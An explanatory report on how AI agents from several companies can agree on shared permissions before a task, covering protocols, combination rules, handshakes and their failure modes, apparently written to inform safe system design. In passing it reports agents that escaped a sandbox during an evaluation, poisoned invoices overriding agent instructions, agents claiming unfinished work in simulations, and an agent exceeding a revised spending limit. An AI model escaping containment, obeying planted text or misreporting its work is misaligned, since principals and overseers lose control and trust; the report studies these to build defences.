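# How several AI agents can agree on permissions before acting, and when the guarantees fail

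## What it means to agree on permissions before acting

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions as well as producing text. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian industry department, describes how they work in a cycle. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out that step, and the result comes back as input for the next one. The agent acts through tools, such as a database query, an email service or a payment interface. When several agents share a task, somebody has to decide what each may do with those tools. The participants can do this in advance by agreeing on a single set of permissions that binds them all, and starting work only once it is in force.

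Every agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose limits it must respect. A permission is a right to perform one kind of action on stated resources within stated limits, such as paying one supplier's invoices up to a certain sum. A task's configuration is the complete set of permissions that applies to everyone in it. Writing limits into an agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will follow them, because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and a sentence planted in an invoice can override the instructions. Permissions therefore need a gate, which is trusted software outside the agent that allows or blocks each action regardless of the model's output.

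### What the current protocols settle

Two open standards carry much of the traffic between agents and the things they work with. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers calls from an agent to a tool. Since July 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, MCP has had no opening handshake or session, and each request carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities. The tool's name is in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the rest of the request. A server that needs a confirmation partway through a call can return a request for input, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), required applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but it acknowledged that the protocol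 cannot enforce this, so the duty falls on whoever builds the application.

Agent2Agent (A2A) covers requests from one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the standard. Each agent publishes an agent card, which lists its skills and its network address in a fixed format. Another agent that has found the card can then send tasks to that address. If an agent lacks the authority for a step, it can pause the task and ask the agent that sent it. If that agent is also working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the question on, until it reaches a person.

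The A2A specification doesn't define the scope of the permission that a person's answer grants, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, as explained in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents. An A2A request also has no field that names the operation. The receiving agent infers the operation from free text, so a gate at that boundary can't look it up by name in a list. Neither protocol defines a set of permissions shared by a whole group of participants. Anyone who wants one has to build it on top, for instance as an A2A extension.

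### Three companies and a batch of invoices

Suppose a buyer, its supplier and a bank want to settle invoices automatically. The buyer's purchasing agent checks each invoice, the supplier's billing agent answers queries about it, and the bank's payment agent moves the money. Before they begin, each agent sends a proposal, which is the configuration it can accept for the task.

| Proposal from | Read invoices | Read contracts | Email the supplier | Make payments |
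|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent (buyer) | yes | yes | yes | up to €5,000 |
| Billing agent (supplier) | yes | no | yes | up to €8,000 |
| Payment agent (bank) | yes | no | yes | up to €3,000 |

A proposal covers the whole task, not just the agent's own part. For example, the billing agent makes no payments, but its proposal includes a limit of €8,000, the largest payment the supplier will let the agents settle without involving a person. Each figure applies to a single payment, and we assume for now that each proposal states its principal's real limits. A fixed rule then combines the three proposals into one configuration.

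### Fixed permissions, single approvals and prior agreement

The three companies could also skip the proposals, and each could give its own agent fixed permissions and let it start. A task can then end up half done even though every agent stays within its permissions. Suppose the purchasing agent finds an invoice for €4,000 in order and emails the supplier that payment is on its way. The supplier ships the next delivery because of that email, and then the bank's gate blocks the payment because it exceeds €3,000.

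Fixed permissions have a deeper weakness, which *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, calls the trust-authorization mismatch. An organisation grants a permission once, but how far the agent deserves trust changes with whatever it has just read. The survey divides an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true, given its inputs), intention (the plan it makes from those beliefs) and permission (what the system lets it do). For example, permission to read email allows an agent both to summarise meeting notes and to pick out password-reset links, and which it does depends on the text in its inputs.

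Shi and colleagues support the point with a proof. For any computer program, one can build an agent with instructions to simulate that program and to delete the system's root directory if, and only if, the simulation halts. A checker that could tell in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break its permissions could therefore also tell whether any given program halts, which no general method can do. The proof is sound, but it only rules out predicting what every agent will attempt, which is narrower than their conclusion that static permissions cannot govern such agents. A gate can block the deletion when the agent attempts it, because it compares each action with a list and needs no prediction. However, it cannot distinguish the meeting notes from the password links, since reading either is the same permitted action.

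AGNTCY draws a related distinction between standing authority, which belongs to the agent, and authority that belongs to one task and ends with it. Its example is an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents told to solve a security benchmark exploited an unknown flaw, escaped their sandbox and reached production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Authority tied to the task might have limited what those agents could reach afterwards. It would hardly have kept them in the sandbox, because an agent that escapes through a flaw bypasses the permission checks, however its permissions are worded.

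Another arrangement is to authorise each action as it comes. In AGNTCY's policy model an administrator lists the tools that an agent may call, and the check runs at the moment of the call, so a change of policy can take effect on the very next one. Shi and colleagues propose something more ambitious, a ratio of trust to risk that the system works out for every action:

safety margin ratio = (trust in the beliefs × trust in the intention) ÷ risk of the action

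The action goes ahead if the ratio of trust to risk is above a high threshold, the system blocks it if the ratio is below a low one, and a person decides in between. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, and a payment carries a risk of 0.4. If trust is 0.9 in the agent's beliefs and 0.8 in its intention, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 1.8, and the payment goes ahead. If the agent then reads an invoice from an unknown sender and trust in its beliefs drops to 0.3, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the system blocks the same payment. Someone must first assign the trust values, which is harder than calculating the ratio.

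When a person has to approve each action, the number of requests becomes a problem. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who over-trust automated output, tire of repeated requests and end up approving by reflex. Judging one step at a time can also miss the purpose of a sequence. Shi and colleagues note that listing the files in a directory looks harmless but may be preparation for deleting them. Approving steps one at a time would not have helped with the €4,000 invoice either, because payment is the last step and the bank refuses it only then.

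Prior agreement moves that refusal to the start. The companies learn of the bank's €3,000 limit before the purchasing agent emails anyone, so they can pass the large invoice to a person or leave it out of the batch. However, the participants have to foresee which actions the task will need, and one slow participant holds up all the others. The agreed configuration is also as static as any other fixed permission, so the mismatch between trust and authorisation applies to it in full. If a poisoned invoice later misleads the purchasing agent, the agreed limits only cap the damage. Prior agreement makes most sense as an outer boundary, with individual actions still checked inside it.

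### Why company boundaries matter

Agreeing on permissions beforehand is hardly worth the effort inside one company, because an administrator who controls every agent can write one configuration and load it into every gate. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in contrast to federated governance, where several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under common rules, and open environments, where agents encounter unfamiliar agents and no common authority exists. The invoice case is federated. In federated governance, the common rules consist of an agreement between the principals (obligations, liability, how to resolve disputes) and a shared infrastructure of message formats, identities and logs. A configuration for one task would connect the two by putting the agreement's general terms into a form that a gate can apply.

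The buyer cannot inspect the billing agent's design, settings or logs, so it has to rely on what the agent declares about the supplier's limits. It also cannot undo a mistake alone. Once an agent has committed its principal and the other side has shipped goods or moved money, reversing the mistake requires cooperation, contract remedies or the courts, all of which work at human speed. Even with a shared message format, two companies may attach different meanings to a field with the same name; Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. In the invoice case, the companies would have to settle whether "up to €3,000" limits each payment or the day's total. Otherwise the bank and the buyer can agree on the same text while the bank means the total and the buyer means each payment.

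One of their hypothetical cases is close to the invoice example. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the company notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access-management system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the corrected limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

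Reid and colleagues suggest several remedies for such cases. One is for both agents to issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before either side commits, which gives the principals something to review. Others are a cooling-off period before the transaction clears and, for agents that hand work to each other, a fresh check of authority at every privileged action. Reid and colleagues present these as options for organisations to weigh, and they cite no trial of the acknowledgement. Their case is also a warning about prior agreement, because a careless protocol would produce an agent that checks its authority only at the start. An agreed configuration therefore needs an expiry date or a way to revoke it.

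Few organisations face the problem yet. Reid and colleagues talked to a selection of companies and concluded that deliberate coordination among several agents was still rare by mid-2026. In the nearest case they mention, the firm Pactum runs agents for Walmart that negotiate with suppliers within set parameters, but a human still negotiates for the supplier.

### What a protocol can promise

It helps to treat a configuration as the set of all actions that it allows, so that "payments up to €3,000" stands for every payment of that size or less. An honest participant is one that follows the protocol and reports its principal's limits truthfully. A protocol for prior agreement may then promise up to four properties:

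1. *Same configuration.* Any two honest participants that hold a configuration for the task hold the same one.
2. *Within every limit.* The configuration allows nothing that any principal forbids. If C is the configuration and Lᵢ is the set of actions that principal i allows, then C ⊆ Lᵢ for every i.
3. *No early start.* No honest participant takes an action in the task before the configuration is in force.
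4. *Checkable records.* An outsider can confirm all this from records, without taking a participant's word for it.

These properties are independent. If all three agents hold a configuration that allows payments up to €4,000, they agree, but the configuration breaks the bank's limit. If the purchasing agent holds "read invoices" while the payment agent holds "read invoices and pay up to €3,000", both configurations are within every limit, but the agents disagree about whether anyone may pay. An agreed configuration within every limit does not help if the purchasing agent has already emailed the supplier based on an earlier draft.

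Checkable records depend on what the participants wrote down. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can produce and anyone can verify. They add that this signature shows that the participant vouched for the record, but does not prove that the action took place.

Computer scientists divide such promises into safety and liveness properties. Safety means that something forbidden never happens, and a violation occurs at a definite moment, such as when a second agent adopts a different configuration or a payment leaves too early. Liveness means that something wanted eventually happens; here, that the protocol finishes and the agents either start work or learn that there will be none. The first three properties in the list are safety properties. A protocol that never finishes satisfies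 all three, because agents that hold no configuration and take no action cannot break a rule, but it is no use to the supplier waiting for its money. Safety and liveness also conflict. If the bank's agent falls silent, the others can wait, perhaps forever, or go on without it and risk exceeding a limit they never received.

### How participants fail

The simplest fault is a crash. The payment agent stops, because its server has failed or its model has timed out, and sends nothing more. Everything it sent before then was true. A crash mainly threatens liveness, but it can also endanger safety if the agent stops when only some participants know the decision.

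An agent can also lie by sending conflicting messages to different participants, which is called equivocation. For example, the purchasing agent, whose job is to pass on the result, might tell the billing agent that the limit is €3,000 and the payment agent that it is €5,000. This threatens the first property, that everyone has the same configuration. Participants can in principle discover the conflict by comparing the messages they received. A participant that may depart from the protocol in any way, including by equivocating, is called a Byzantine agent.

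Misreporting is harder to catch because the messages themselves can be valid. Suppose the payment agent proposes €9,000 although the bank allows €3,000. It sends the same signed proposal to everyone and follows every step. All participants end up with the same configuration, nobody starts early, and the records match. The configuration may still exceed what the bank allows, because the protocol relied on the agent's own report of the limit. Agents do misreport in experiments. Reid and colleagues point to bad-faith bargaining in simulations of trading and investment. Their examples of the tactic are an agent that claims to have completed a job it did not finish and one that overstates its need for a shared resource. They stress that the tactic can emerge while the agent is running, so a principal that has committed to fair dealing may not know about it. A misreport need not involve deceit.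 The procurement agent in the hardware purchase was still working from an authority of $20,000 after its principal had cut the limit to $10,000, so any proposal it had sent in those days would have been false.

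## Combining several proposals into one set of permissions

The combination rule merges the proposals into one set of permissions. If every proposal states its principal's real limits, this rule alone determines whether the result stays within all of them. Most of the systems below use some version of a rule that keeps a permission only if every proposal contains it.

### Stricter and looser configurations

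One configuration is stricter than another when the set of actions it allows lies inside the set the other allows. For example, "payments up to €3,000" is stricter than "payments up to €5,000". Many pairs can't be ranked this way. A configuration that allows reading contracts and paying up to €3,000 is neither stricter nor looser than one that forbids reading contracts and allows payments up to €5,000, because each allows something the other forbids.

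Even then there is a loosest configuration that is no looser than either of them, and mathematicians call it the meet. For the pair just described, it forbids contracts and allows payments up to €3,000. In terms of sets the meet is the intersection, so it contains an action exactly when every proposal does. Two conditions define the meet C of proposals P₁ to Pₙ:

- C ⊆ Pᵢ for every i.
- If some other configuration D also satisfies D ⊆ Pᵢ for every i, then D ⊆ C.

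The first condition keeps the result within every limit, and the second rules out needless strictness. Without the second, a rule that always returned the empty configuration would meet the requirements, and no invoice would get paid.

### Combining field by field

A gate can't store a list of every possible payment, so a practical proposal consists of fields such as a list of tools or a spending cap. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses seven fields to describe a company's rules for an agent, each with its own method for combining values.

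| Field | Combined value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security profile, from Low to Very High | the stricter of the two | Medium and High give High |
| Tools T | T₁ ∩ T₂ | {search, email} and {email, pay} give {email} |
| Memory and data M | M₁ ∩ M₂ | {invoices, contracts} and {invoices} give {invoices} |
| Budget B | min(B₁, B₂) | €50 and €30 give €30 |
| Rule on saving usable output before the money runs out | the stricter of the two | save at 60% or at 80% of budget gives 60% |
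| Human approval h | needed if either side needs it | no and yes give yes |
| Evidence to record E | E₁ ∪ E₂ | {amount} and {approver} give {amount, approver} |

The budget in their paper is the cost of running the agents, but the same rule works for a cap on payments. Permissions shrink and duties pile up, which may look like two different operations. They fit together because a duty also narrows what an agent can do. If payments need a person's approval and a log entry, the gate lets through only payments that have both. (Tripathi and colleagues draw their order with stricter configurations higher up, so they call the result a join or least upper bound. It is the same configuration as the meet here.)

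They prove two theorems, one for each condition above. The first is that the combined configuration has no tool, data or budget that either input lacks, and drops no approval or evidence duty. This holds field by field, because T₁ ∩ T₂ lies inside both T₁ and T₂, the smaller budget is no larger than either, and the union of the evidence duties contains both lists. The second theorem is that the result is no stricter than it has to be. If a configuration is at least as strict as both inputs, its tools all lie in both T₁ and T₂, and therefore in T₁ ∩ T₂. Its budget is at most B₁ and at most B₂, so it is at most the smaller of the two. The same reasoning applies to the other fields, so this configuration is at least as strict as the combined one.

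The proofs are short, done on paper, and correct. But they cover only the fields as written, and the information in those fields can be wrong. When Tripathi and colleagues tested a system built on the algebra, it let through 44 of 842 rule-breaking actions. They trace the misses to causes such as mislabelled documents and incomplete descriptions of tools. Their setting is a single company that combines the rules of its platform, teams, users and agents. The mathematics does not depend on this, but they did not test it on proposals from separate companies.

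Different companies' fields may measure different things. If the bank's €3,000 caps each payment and the buyer's €5,000 caps the day's total, taking the smaller number gives the wrong answer. The correct meet keeps both caps, in separate fields. Two agents working in parallel could also each spend all that remains of a shared total, so Tripathi and colleagues require the shares handed out at any moment to add up to no more than the remaining budget.

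Other designs use nearly the same rule. *Bounded Agents* (2026) intersects the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and it keeps every prohibition from either side, including bans on certain pairs of actions. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) takes the minimum of numeric limits, intersects the allowed patterns, and keeps every denied pattern and every required attestation from either side. *Bounded Agents* points out that the result can only be as precise as the vocabulary. If "send email" is a single type of action, for example, the companies can't agree to allow replies to the supplier but forbid attachments.

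### Combining decisions instead of documents

Tether, a Google DeepMind monitor for coding agents, offers a different way to build a meet. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the system, works out what the command did, and keeps the effects only if a policy approves them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) orders policies by permissiveness. One policy is looser than another if it allows everything the other allows, in every state of the system. The policy that always denies is at the bottom of the order, and the one that always allows is at the top. A policy author can write "require" to form a meet, which allows an action only if both policies do, or "grant" to form a join, which allows it if either does.

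The phrase "in every state" matters because Tether's decisions depend on what has already happened. Tether may let an agent upload a report, but it blocks the upload once the agent has copied sensitive data into that report. The seven fields of Tripathi and colleagues describe a configuration at one moment, and their system has to recompute it as the budget shrinks or approvals arrive.

Sistla and colleagues proved the main properties in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The order in which an author lists rules and policies does not affect the decision, and nothing can override the denial of a required policy. A grant takes effect only where no local rule matches the action. The Lean proof is stronger evidence than a proof on paper, but it covers the policy engine and not the part that works out what a command did. They tested that part on randomly generated cases.

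Tether combines policies that one operator wrote for one agent, so it would need adapting for the three companies. It can check each action against every policy in turn, so it never has to merge them into one document. The field-by-field method is more convenient for agreeing in advance because it produces a single text that the participants can compare and sign. Loading all three proposals into every gate instead would reveal each company's limits to the others.

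A join of the three proposals would let the agents read contracts and pay up to €8,000, which is more than twice the bank's limit. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into the software around agents, treats this as a choice between "all-of" and "any-of" authority. A purchase that the requester, the manager and the finance department must all authorise is all-of, while an emergency exception that any senior clinician may authorise is any-of. All-of is the default, and to use any-of a designer must declare it for that class of action and state who may give the authorisation.

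### The invoice example

The buyer proposes a payment limit of €5,000, the supplier €8,000 and the bank €3,000, and only the buyer allows contracts. The meet of these proposals allows reading invoices, emailing the supplier and making payments up to €3,000.

The order of the proposals makes no difference. Combining the buyer's with the supplier's gives invoices, email and €5,000, and the bank's proposal then lowers the limit to €3,000. If the bank's and the supplier's come first, the limit is €3,000 from the start and the buyer's proposal leaves it there. In general, three laws hold for intersections, and also for minimums and unions:

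- A ⊓ B = B ⊓ A
- (A ⊓ B) ⊓ C = A ⊓ (B ⊓ C)
- A ⊓ A = A

The first two laws mean that participants who receive the proposals in different orders still compute the same configuration. The third means that a proposal that arrives twice because of a network retry doesn't change the result. The laws don't guarantee agreement if the participants start from different proposals.

Here the result equals the bank's proposal because that proposal is at least as strict as the others in every field. If the buyer's limit were €2,000, the result would match none of the proposals.

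The combined permissions also stop the purchasing agent from reading the buyer's own contracts during the task, because the supplier's and the bank's proposals deny access to contracts. Neither company has much reason to care what the buyer reads in its own files, but a plain meet gives every participant a veto over every field, including fields that don't concern it. *SARC* suggests a remedy, since each of its rules names the principals whose authority it depends on. The companies could agree beforehand that access to the buyer's contracts depends on the buyer alone, so no other company could veto it.

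### What silence means

The payment agent moves money, so its proposal might list invoices and payments up to €3,000 but omit email. An intersection treats omitted permissions as forbidden, so the combined permissions would exclude email. The purchasing agent could then no longer ask the supplier about a wrong total, even though no company objected to email. Treating every omission as consent would be worse. If the supplier proposed a permission that the bank's software didn't recognize, such as changing the account that receives the money, the bank would be treated as having approved it.

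Access control researchers studied this problem long before language models. *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, by Bruns and Huth, describes a language in which a policy can return grant, deny, conflict or gap for a request, where gap means the policy doesn't cover it. Pooling the results of two policies turns a grant and a gap into a grant, and a grant and a denial into a conflict. Separate operators then turn the remaining gaps and conflicts into denials or grants, so the policy's author has to choose explicitly how to resolve them.

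*A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two rules that differ only in how they treat a policy that neither permits nor denies a request. Weak consensus permits a request if at least one policy permits it and none denies it. Strong consensus permits it only if every policy permits it. If the payment agent's policy doesn't cover email, weak consensus allows the email and strong consensus reports a conflict.

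Leaving the choice to each gate is risky. Li and colleagues found this in XACML, a standard language for access-control policies. When no policy covers a request, XACML returns "not applicable". One type of gate then denies the request, another permits it, and for a third the standard doesn't define what happens. So even if the buyer and the bank hold identical texts, the buyer's gate could allow a kind of email that the bank's gate blocks.

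The simplest solution is to require every proposal to include an answer for every item on a shared list. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents preserve a user's limits as they pass work along, includes a defence that does this. Its policies contain a rule for every tool, and the rule for a disabled tool is "never". Several companies would also need a "no objection" answer, in addition to "allowed" and "not allowed". In the algebra, "no objection" is the loosest value a field can take. For a payment limit, that value is infinity, which leaves the others' limits unchanged because min(5,000, 8,000, ∞) = 5,000.

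If all three agents answer "no objection" to an action that none of them asked for, the meet allows it. The rule should therefore also require at least one explicit "allowed", as weak consensus does. This weakens the first theorem a little, because an additional participant can now loosen the result by being the first to say "allowed". The result is still within every limit, since a principal with no objection does not forbid the action.

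The same exception appears in a working design by the data company Redpanda, which places a checkpoint between agents and their tools. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, prove that adding a restriction can never widen what an agent may do, but the proof applies only after the data's owner has permitted the call. Calls that the owner's policy doesn't mention are denied by default, whereas a missing policy for the individual agent adds no restriction. Both defaults are sensible, and the system fixes in advance which one applies to each kind of policy.

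### Thresholds and weighted scores

The meet is a unanimity rule because a single refusal can remove a permission. A threshold rule instead allows an action if k of the n participants support it. Li and colleagues describe two majority versions. One requires more than half of all policies to permit the request, and the other compares permits with denials and ignores policies that neither permit nor deny it.

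For a numeric limit, a k-of-n rule sets the limit at the k-th highest figure proposed. The three figures in the invoice case are €8,000, €5,000 and €3,000, so requiring one supporter gives €8,000, requiring two gives €5,000 and requiring all three gives €3,000. The two-of-three rule therefore allows payments above the bank's €3,000 limit. If the bank's gate still enforces that limit, a €4,000 payment again fails only at the last step, and prior agreement was supposed to prevent such late failures.

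A threshold can even produce a configuration that no participant accepts. Suppose the buyer accepts contracts and email, the supplier accepts email and payments, and the bank accepts contracts and payments. Each permission has two supporters, so a two-of-three rule allows all three, although each company refuses one of them. A meet can't do this, because it allows only permissions found in every proposal, but in this example it allows none.

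So thresholds have a real advantage when a participant is faulty or obstructive. Under unanimity, one agent that proposes nothing stops the task for everyone, while a two-of-three rule can carry on without it. They suit participants that give opinions, such as three reviewers who judge whether an invoice looks genuine. A spending limit is a different matter, since the bank's customers and regulators will hold the bank to it however the others vote. (Whether agents could gain by lying under these rules is a separate question.)

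Weighted scoring even lets strong support from some participants outweigh an objection from another. Suppose each agent scores a proposed €5,000 limit from 0 to 1, and the group accepts it if the average reaches 0.6. The buyer and the supplier each give 0.9, and the bank gives 0.1. The average is 1.9 / 3 ≈ 0.63, so the limit passes despite the bank's objection.

*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) reports an experiment at the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander that compared such a score with a veto. It used six evaluators, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, each with a speciality such as correctness of proofs, simplicity or efficiency. They judged six designs for protocols that let computers agree even if some of them send false messages. All six designs had already passed a check of basic requirements.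 Each evaluator scored every design using a questionnaire, recommended acceptance or a veto, and listed concrete objections.

| Rule | Designs accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Any evaluator can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule designed by the evaluators, first version | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |

The veto led to deadlock because the evaluators who cared about proofs objected to the efficient designs, while those who cared about efficiency objected to the designs with careful proofs. The evaluators then designed a compromise. It rejects a design if another one does at least as well with every evaluator and better with at least one, or if the design falls too far short of any evaluator's favourite. Each remaining design needs enough supporters and must have no concrete objections still open. The support requirement relaxes over a fixed number of rounds.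 The revision adjusted settings such as the permitted shortfall. It needed agreement from at least four of the six evaluators, and five agreed.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz ran each rule once and had no independent measure of which designs deserved acceptance, so three accepted designs are not necessarily a better outcome than two. They also didn't test evaluators that try to manipulate the result. The contrast between zero and six nevertheless shows how much the rule can matter when the judgements stay the same.

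Unlike those designs, permissions let the companies cut a proposal down without rejecting it. Suppose again that the buyer's limit is €2,000. If the companies voted on whole proposals and each had a veto, all three proposals would fail, because the buyer's includes contracts and the other two exceed €2,000. The meet still allows invoices, email and payments up to €2,000.

### When the result is too small for the task

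The meet can still leave too few permissions for the task, and the risk grows with the number of participants. Suppose a task needs four permissions, and each of three participants independently has a 95% chance of accepting each one. The chance that everyone accepts all four is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. Real refusals are not independent, but a few cautious participants can block a task even if each accepts most of the permissions it needs.

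Researchers measured the drawbacks of strictness in two of the systems above. Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with a simpler one that checked only user roles and lists of allowed tools. The stricter system intervened in 94.8% of rule-breaking actions, up from 67.1%, but also in 4.2% of harmless ones, up from 2.1%. Agents completed 86.9% of their tasks under the stricter system and 90.7% under the simpler one. The systems differ in more than the combination rule, so these figures reflect the combined effect of all their differences.

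The drop was larger in the benchmark of Millstone and colleagues, where agents worked with imitations of two office systems for tracking requests. With the checkpoint in place, the share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The rate at which protected data leaked or a forbidden action went through also fell, from 57.6% to 0.2%, and the share of work that was both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. Some of the lost output was therefore work that the agents had managed only by breaking a rule.

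Before any agent starts, a protocol should check that the meet permits every action the task needs. If N is the set of needed actions and C is the agreed configuration, the test is whether N ⊆ C. *SARC* stops a workflow when the combined authority is empty, but this check would miss a configuration that only allows reading invoices when the task is to pay them. Tripathi and colleagues come closer, because their system refuses a chain of calls if the combined tool list lacks a tool that the action needs. Both their check and the subset test depend on a correct list of the task's needs, which is difficult to write when an agent plans its steps as it goes.

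If the batch contains a €4,000 invoice, the meet fails the test, and the protocol can abort, ask the participants for new proposals, or ask them for a smaller task. Aborting is safe but leaves the supplier unpaid. The simplest change here is to remove the large invoice from the batch. *SARC* forbids agents to settle such conflicts by chatting in natural language, because nobody could audit the outcome afterwards. Revised proposals in the same fixed format avoid that problem, but the protocol then needs a limit on the number of rounds, because two agents that keep disagreeing could go on forever.

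The third option is to ask a person, who may know that the bank would make an exception for this supplier. Only someone with authority over the bank's limit can grant the exception, and the answer should come back as a new proposal from the bank. The participants then compute the meet again with limits of €5,000, €8,000 and, say, €4,000. If the coordinator instead wrote the person's figure directly into the combined configuration, an answer of €6,000 would also override the buyer's €5,000 limit.

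## Layered handshakes between two agents

A combination rule takes proposals as input, and each company has to know that a proposal really comes from the agent it names. Two agents can settle this in a handshake, the messages they exchange before starting the task. The handshake usually has layers, and each layer uses the output of the one before it.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | What the next layer relies on |
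|---|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | identity cards and fresh random numbers | a public key for each agent | whatever this key signs comes from this agent |
| State capabilities | signed lists of what each agent can do | a checked list for each agent | the list is current and belongs to the agent that sent it |
| Exchange policies | each principal's limits for this partner | two sets of limits | the limits come from the principals |
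| Compute permissions | the lists and the limits | one set of permissions for the session | both agents used the same inputs |
| Sign the result | the permissions and hashes of all earlier documents | a signed record with an expiry date | gates and auditors can check the record |

### InterSAGE, layer by layer

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the most complete designs of this kind. Its four layers are identity, discovery, trust negotiation and accountability. Trust negotiation covers the last three rows of the table, and accountability covers the records that agents keep afterwards. The position paper argues informally that the design is secure and leaves formal verification and performance tests to later work.

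Suppose the buyer's purchasing agent opens a handshake with the bank's payment agent. Each holds an identity card signed by a registry, which plays the role that certificate authorities play for websites:

card = Sign(agent identifier ‖ public key ‖ S_max)

The symbol ‖ joins the items, and S_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. Before signing, the registry checks who developed the agent, which code it runs, who operates it and in what environment. Someone who steals the operator's login can't get a card for different code, because the developer's signature would be missing. The private key stays in what Zou and colleagues call the kernel, trusted software that signs on the agent's behalf. The language model has no access to the key, so a poisoned invoice can't make the model reveal it, although the invoice may still cause the model to request signatures.

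The discovery layer takes these cards and adds a signed credential for every skill (code the agent has installed) and every tool (an outside service it may call). The company that supplies the skill or tool issues the credential. The other agent then makes four checks:

- The issuer's signature is valid.
- The credential names the agent that presents it.
- The permissions that the skill or tool requires lie within S_max.
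- The credential has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.

If the payment agent shows a credential for the bank's payment system but its card doesn't include payments, the third check fails. Agents can also publish free-text tags such as "financial-analysis", which help others find them but grant no permissions.

Trust negotiation starts from the checked cards. The purchasing agent's kernel generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it with a signature. The payment agent's kernel verifies the signature and replies with a signed nonce of its own. The permissions of the session are then an intersection, as in the combination rules above:

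S_session = S_policy ∩ S_max(purchasing agent) ∩ S_max(payment agent)

S_policy is what the responding agent, here the payment agent, will allow this partner to do. The bank might accept only agents from developers it trusts, or require a minimum level of identity checking. Without such a policy, the result is the intersection of the two cards. Each kernel then issues a session token that contains the permissions and an expiry time.

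From then on, the kernel signs a record of every action. Each record includes a hash of the previous record, which is a short value computed from its text. If anyone later edits a record, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the next record.

### A chain that can only narrow

Zou and colleagues describe the whole path to a session as a narrowing chain, in which four parties in turn can reduce the permissions but never add to them. With invented figures for the developer, the purchasing agent's payment limit might develop like this:

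| Stage | Decision | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | declares the most the software is built to handle | €50,000 |
| Operator (the buyer) | chooses a limit for its own agent | €5,000 |
| Registry | checks that the buyer's limit is within the developer's, and signs the card | €5,000 |
| Session | intersects the card with the bank's €3,000 | €3,000 |

The permissions satisfy S_session ⊆ S_max ⊆ S_declared, and adding an extra one would require forging a signature. If an employee of the buyer enters €80,000 by mistake, the registry will not sign. If the employee enters €9,000 instead of €5,000, the mistake passes because €9,000 is within the developer's limit.

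Zou and colleagues' argument that a badly configured policy can never grant unauthorised permissions holds only if everything within S_max counts as authorised. If the bank meant to cap new customers at €1,000 but forgot to put this in its policy, the session allows €3,000. The chain also depends on the registry, since anyone who stole its signing key could issue any card.

An agent can create helpers under the same principle. A helper's permissions must lie within its parent's, it must expire no later than the parent's card, and revoking the parent revokes the helper. The purchasing agent could appoint a helper to check totals, but it couldn't appoint the bank's agent, because a helper always belongs to the same organisation as its parent. Agents from different companies can agree on permissions only through the handshake.

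InterSAGE would need two changes before the three companies could use it. It draws its permissions from a fixed list of broad classes, such as reading files or fetching data from a network, so it would need a way to express amounts of money. S_max would also need to change, because it describes what an agent may do itself. The purchasing agent never moves money, so its card would normally omit payments, and the intersection with the payment agent's card would omit them too. Intersection works for the invoice task only because each proposal covers the whole task.

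### Why each layer must be tied to the earlier ones

A handshake can pass every check and still produce the wrong result. Suppose that in March a bank gave its payment agent a signed capability list allowing payments up to €10,000, valid until the end of the year. In June the bank lowered the limit to €3,000 and issued a new list. In September the purchasing agent opens a session and fetches the payment agent's list from a directory, where an attacker has replaced the new list with the March one.

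The March list has a genuine signature, names the right agent and hasn't expired. The real payment agent is taking part, so its identity check passes too. The purchasing agent now computes min(5,000, 10,000) = €5,000, while the payment agent uses its current list and computes €3,000. They hold different configurations, although each document passed its checks. A directory that is slow to update would cause the same mismatch without an attacker. Revoking the March list helps only if the bank remembers to do so and the purchasing agent checks for revocations.

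The remedy is to make each layer include a hash of everything before it:

- h₁ = H(both identity cards, both nonces)
- h₂ = H(h₁, both capability lists)
- h₃ = H(h₂, both policies)
- h₄ = H(h₃, permissions for the session)

Both agents sign h₄. Because the purchasing agent holds the March list, it computes a different h₂ than the payment agent does, and therefore a different h₄. The payment agent's signature doesn't match the purchasing agent's h₄, so the handshake stops before any work begins. If the hashes left out one layer, an attacker could swap that layer's documents without invalidating the signature. The nonces guard against replaying the entire March handshake, because a signature made in March covers the nonces used then.

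None of this helps if the payment agent itself sends the March list, since it will then sign a matching hash. The other side can only insist on short expiry dates and check for revocation.

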